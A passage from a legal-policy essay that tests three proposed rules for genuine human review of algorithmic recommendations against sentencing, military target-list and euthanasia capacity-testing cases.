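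Suppose a man has killed a neighbour who taunted him for months about his dead son, and a program recommends 12 years in prison. Provocation is one of Vos's examples, so the right clearly applies. But a judge who sees the recommendation, spends 20 minutes on the man's letter and imposes 12 years has arguably given the case material consideration, even if the recommendation influenced her more than the letter did.

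The SCHUFA rule would apply to a judge who nearly always follows the program, but the man's lawyer would need her record in other cases to show that she does. The rule might also wrongly apply to a careful judge who agrees with a good program. The decide-first rule works best here, but it would still fail if another program had summarised the witness statements and left out the taunts. "The evidence" in that rule therefore has to mean the original statements.

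An officer who receives a list of 100 suspected fighters is a harder case. Vos's right probably wouldn't cover it, since an army can argue that identifying fighters takes evidence rather than empathy. The men on the list also can't claim a right if they don't know that anyone is considering them. The SCHUFA rule works better here, because the list itself would count as the decision if the officer spent 20 seconds on each name and approved 98 of them. However, the GDPR doesn't cover military operations, so states would have to write the rule into a treaty or their own military law, and the army would hold most of the proof.

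The decide-first rule doesn't fit the list as drafted, because without the machine nobody would have looked at these 100 men. An army could adapt the rule by giving analysts the raw evidence without the machine's verdict, mixed with files on people the machine had cleared. At 30 minutes each, the 100 files alone would take 50 hours, or a day's work for about six analysts. There is time for that before a planned strike, but a unit under fire could not wait, and the exception for emergencies would need tight limits.

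In the third case, a woman asks for euthanasia at a hospital where software tests mental capacity. Vos's right should guarantee her a conversation with a doctor, though Nitschke, who wants software to test capacity, might say that the test doesn't require empathy. The right wouldn't require a human to press the syringe. The SCHUFA rule would forbid both software that decides alone and a doctor who copies its verdict. But the legislature would have to leave out the GDPR's exception for consent, since the test is meant to establish whether she can consent.

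The decide-first rule suits a system with two independent doctors, who could each record an opinion before seeing the software's or the other's. Thirty minutes is too short for a doctor to notice that a son has coached his mother, so the rule should require a second visit on another day. It would also have to apply to anyone who supplies the means of death, not only doctors. Otherwise, someone could still lend the mother a capsule that unlocks after an online test.

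All three rules also need a penalty. If a judge breaks the rule, a higher court can cancel the sentence and have another judge start again, although the defendant may have spent a year in prison by then. Nobody can reopen the decision once a person has died in an air strike or by euthanasia. Before either act takes place, someone outside the process has to check that the human did the work, and officials who skip that work should face punishment even if the machine was right.
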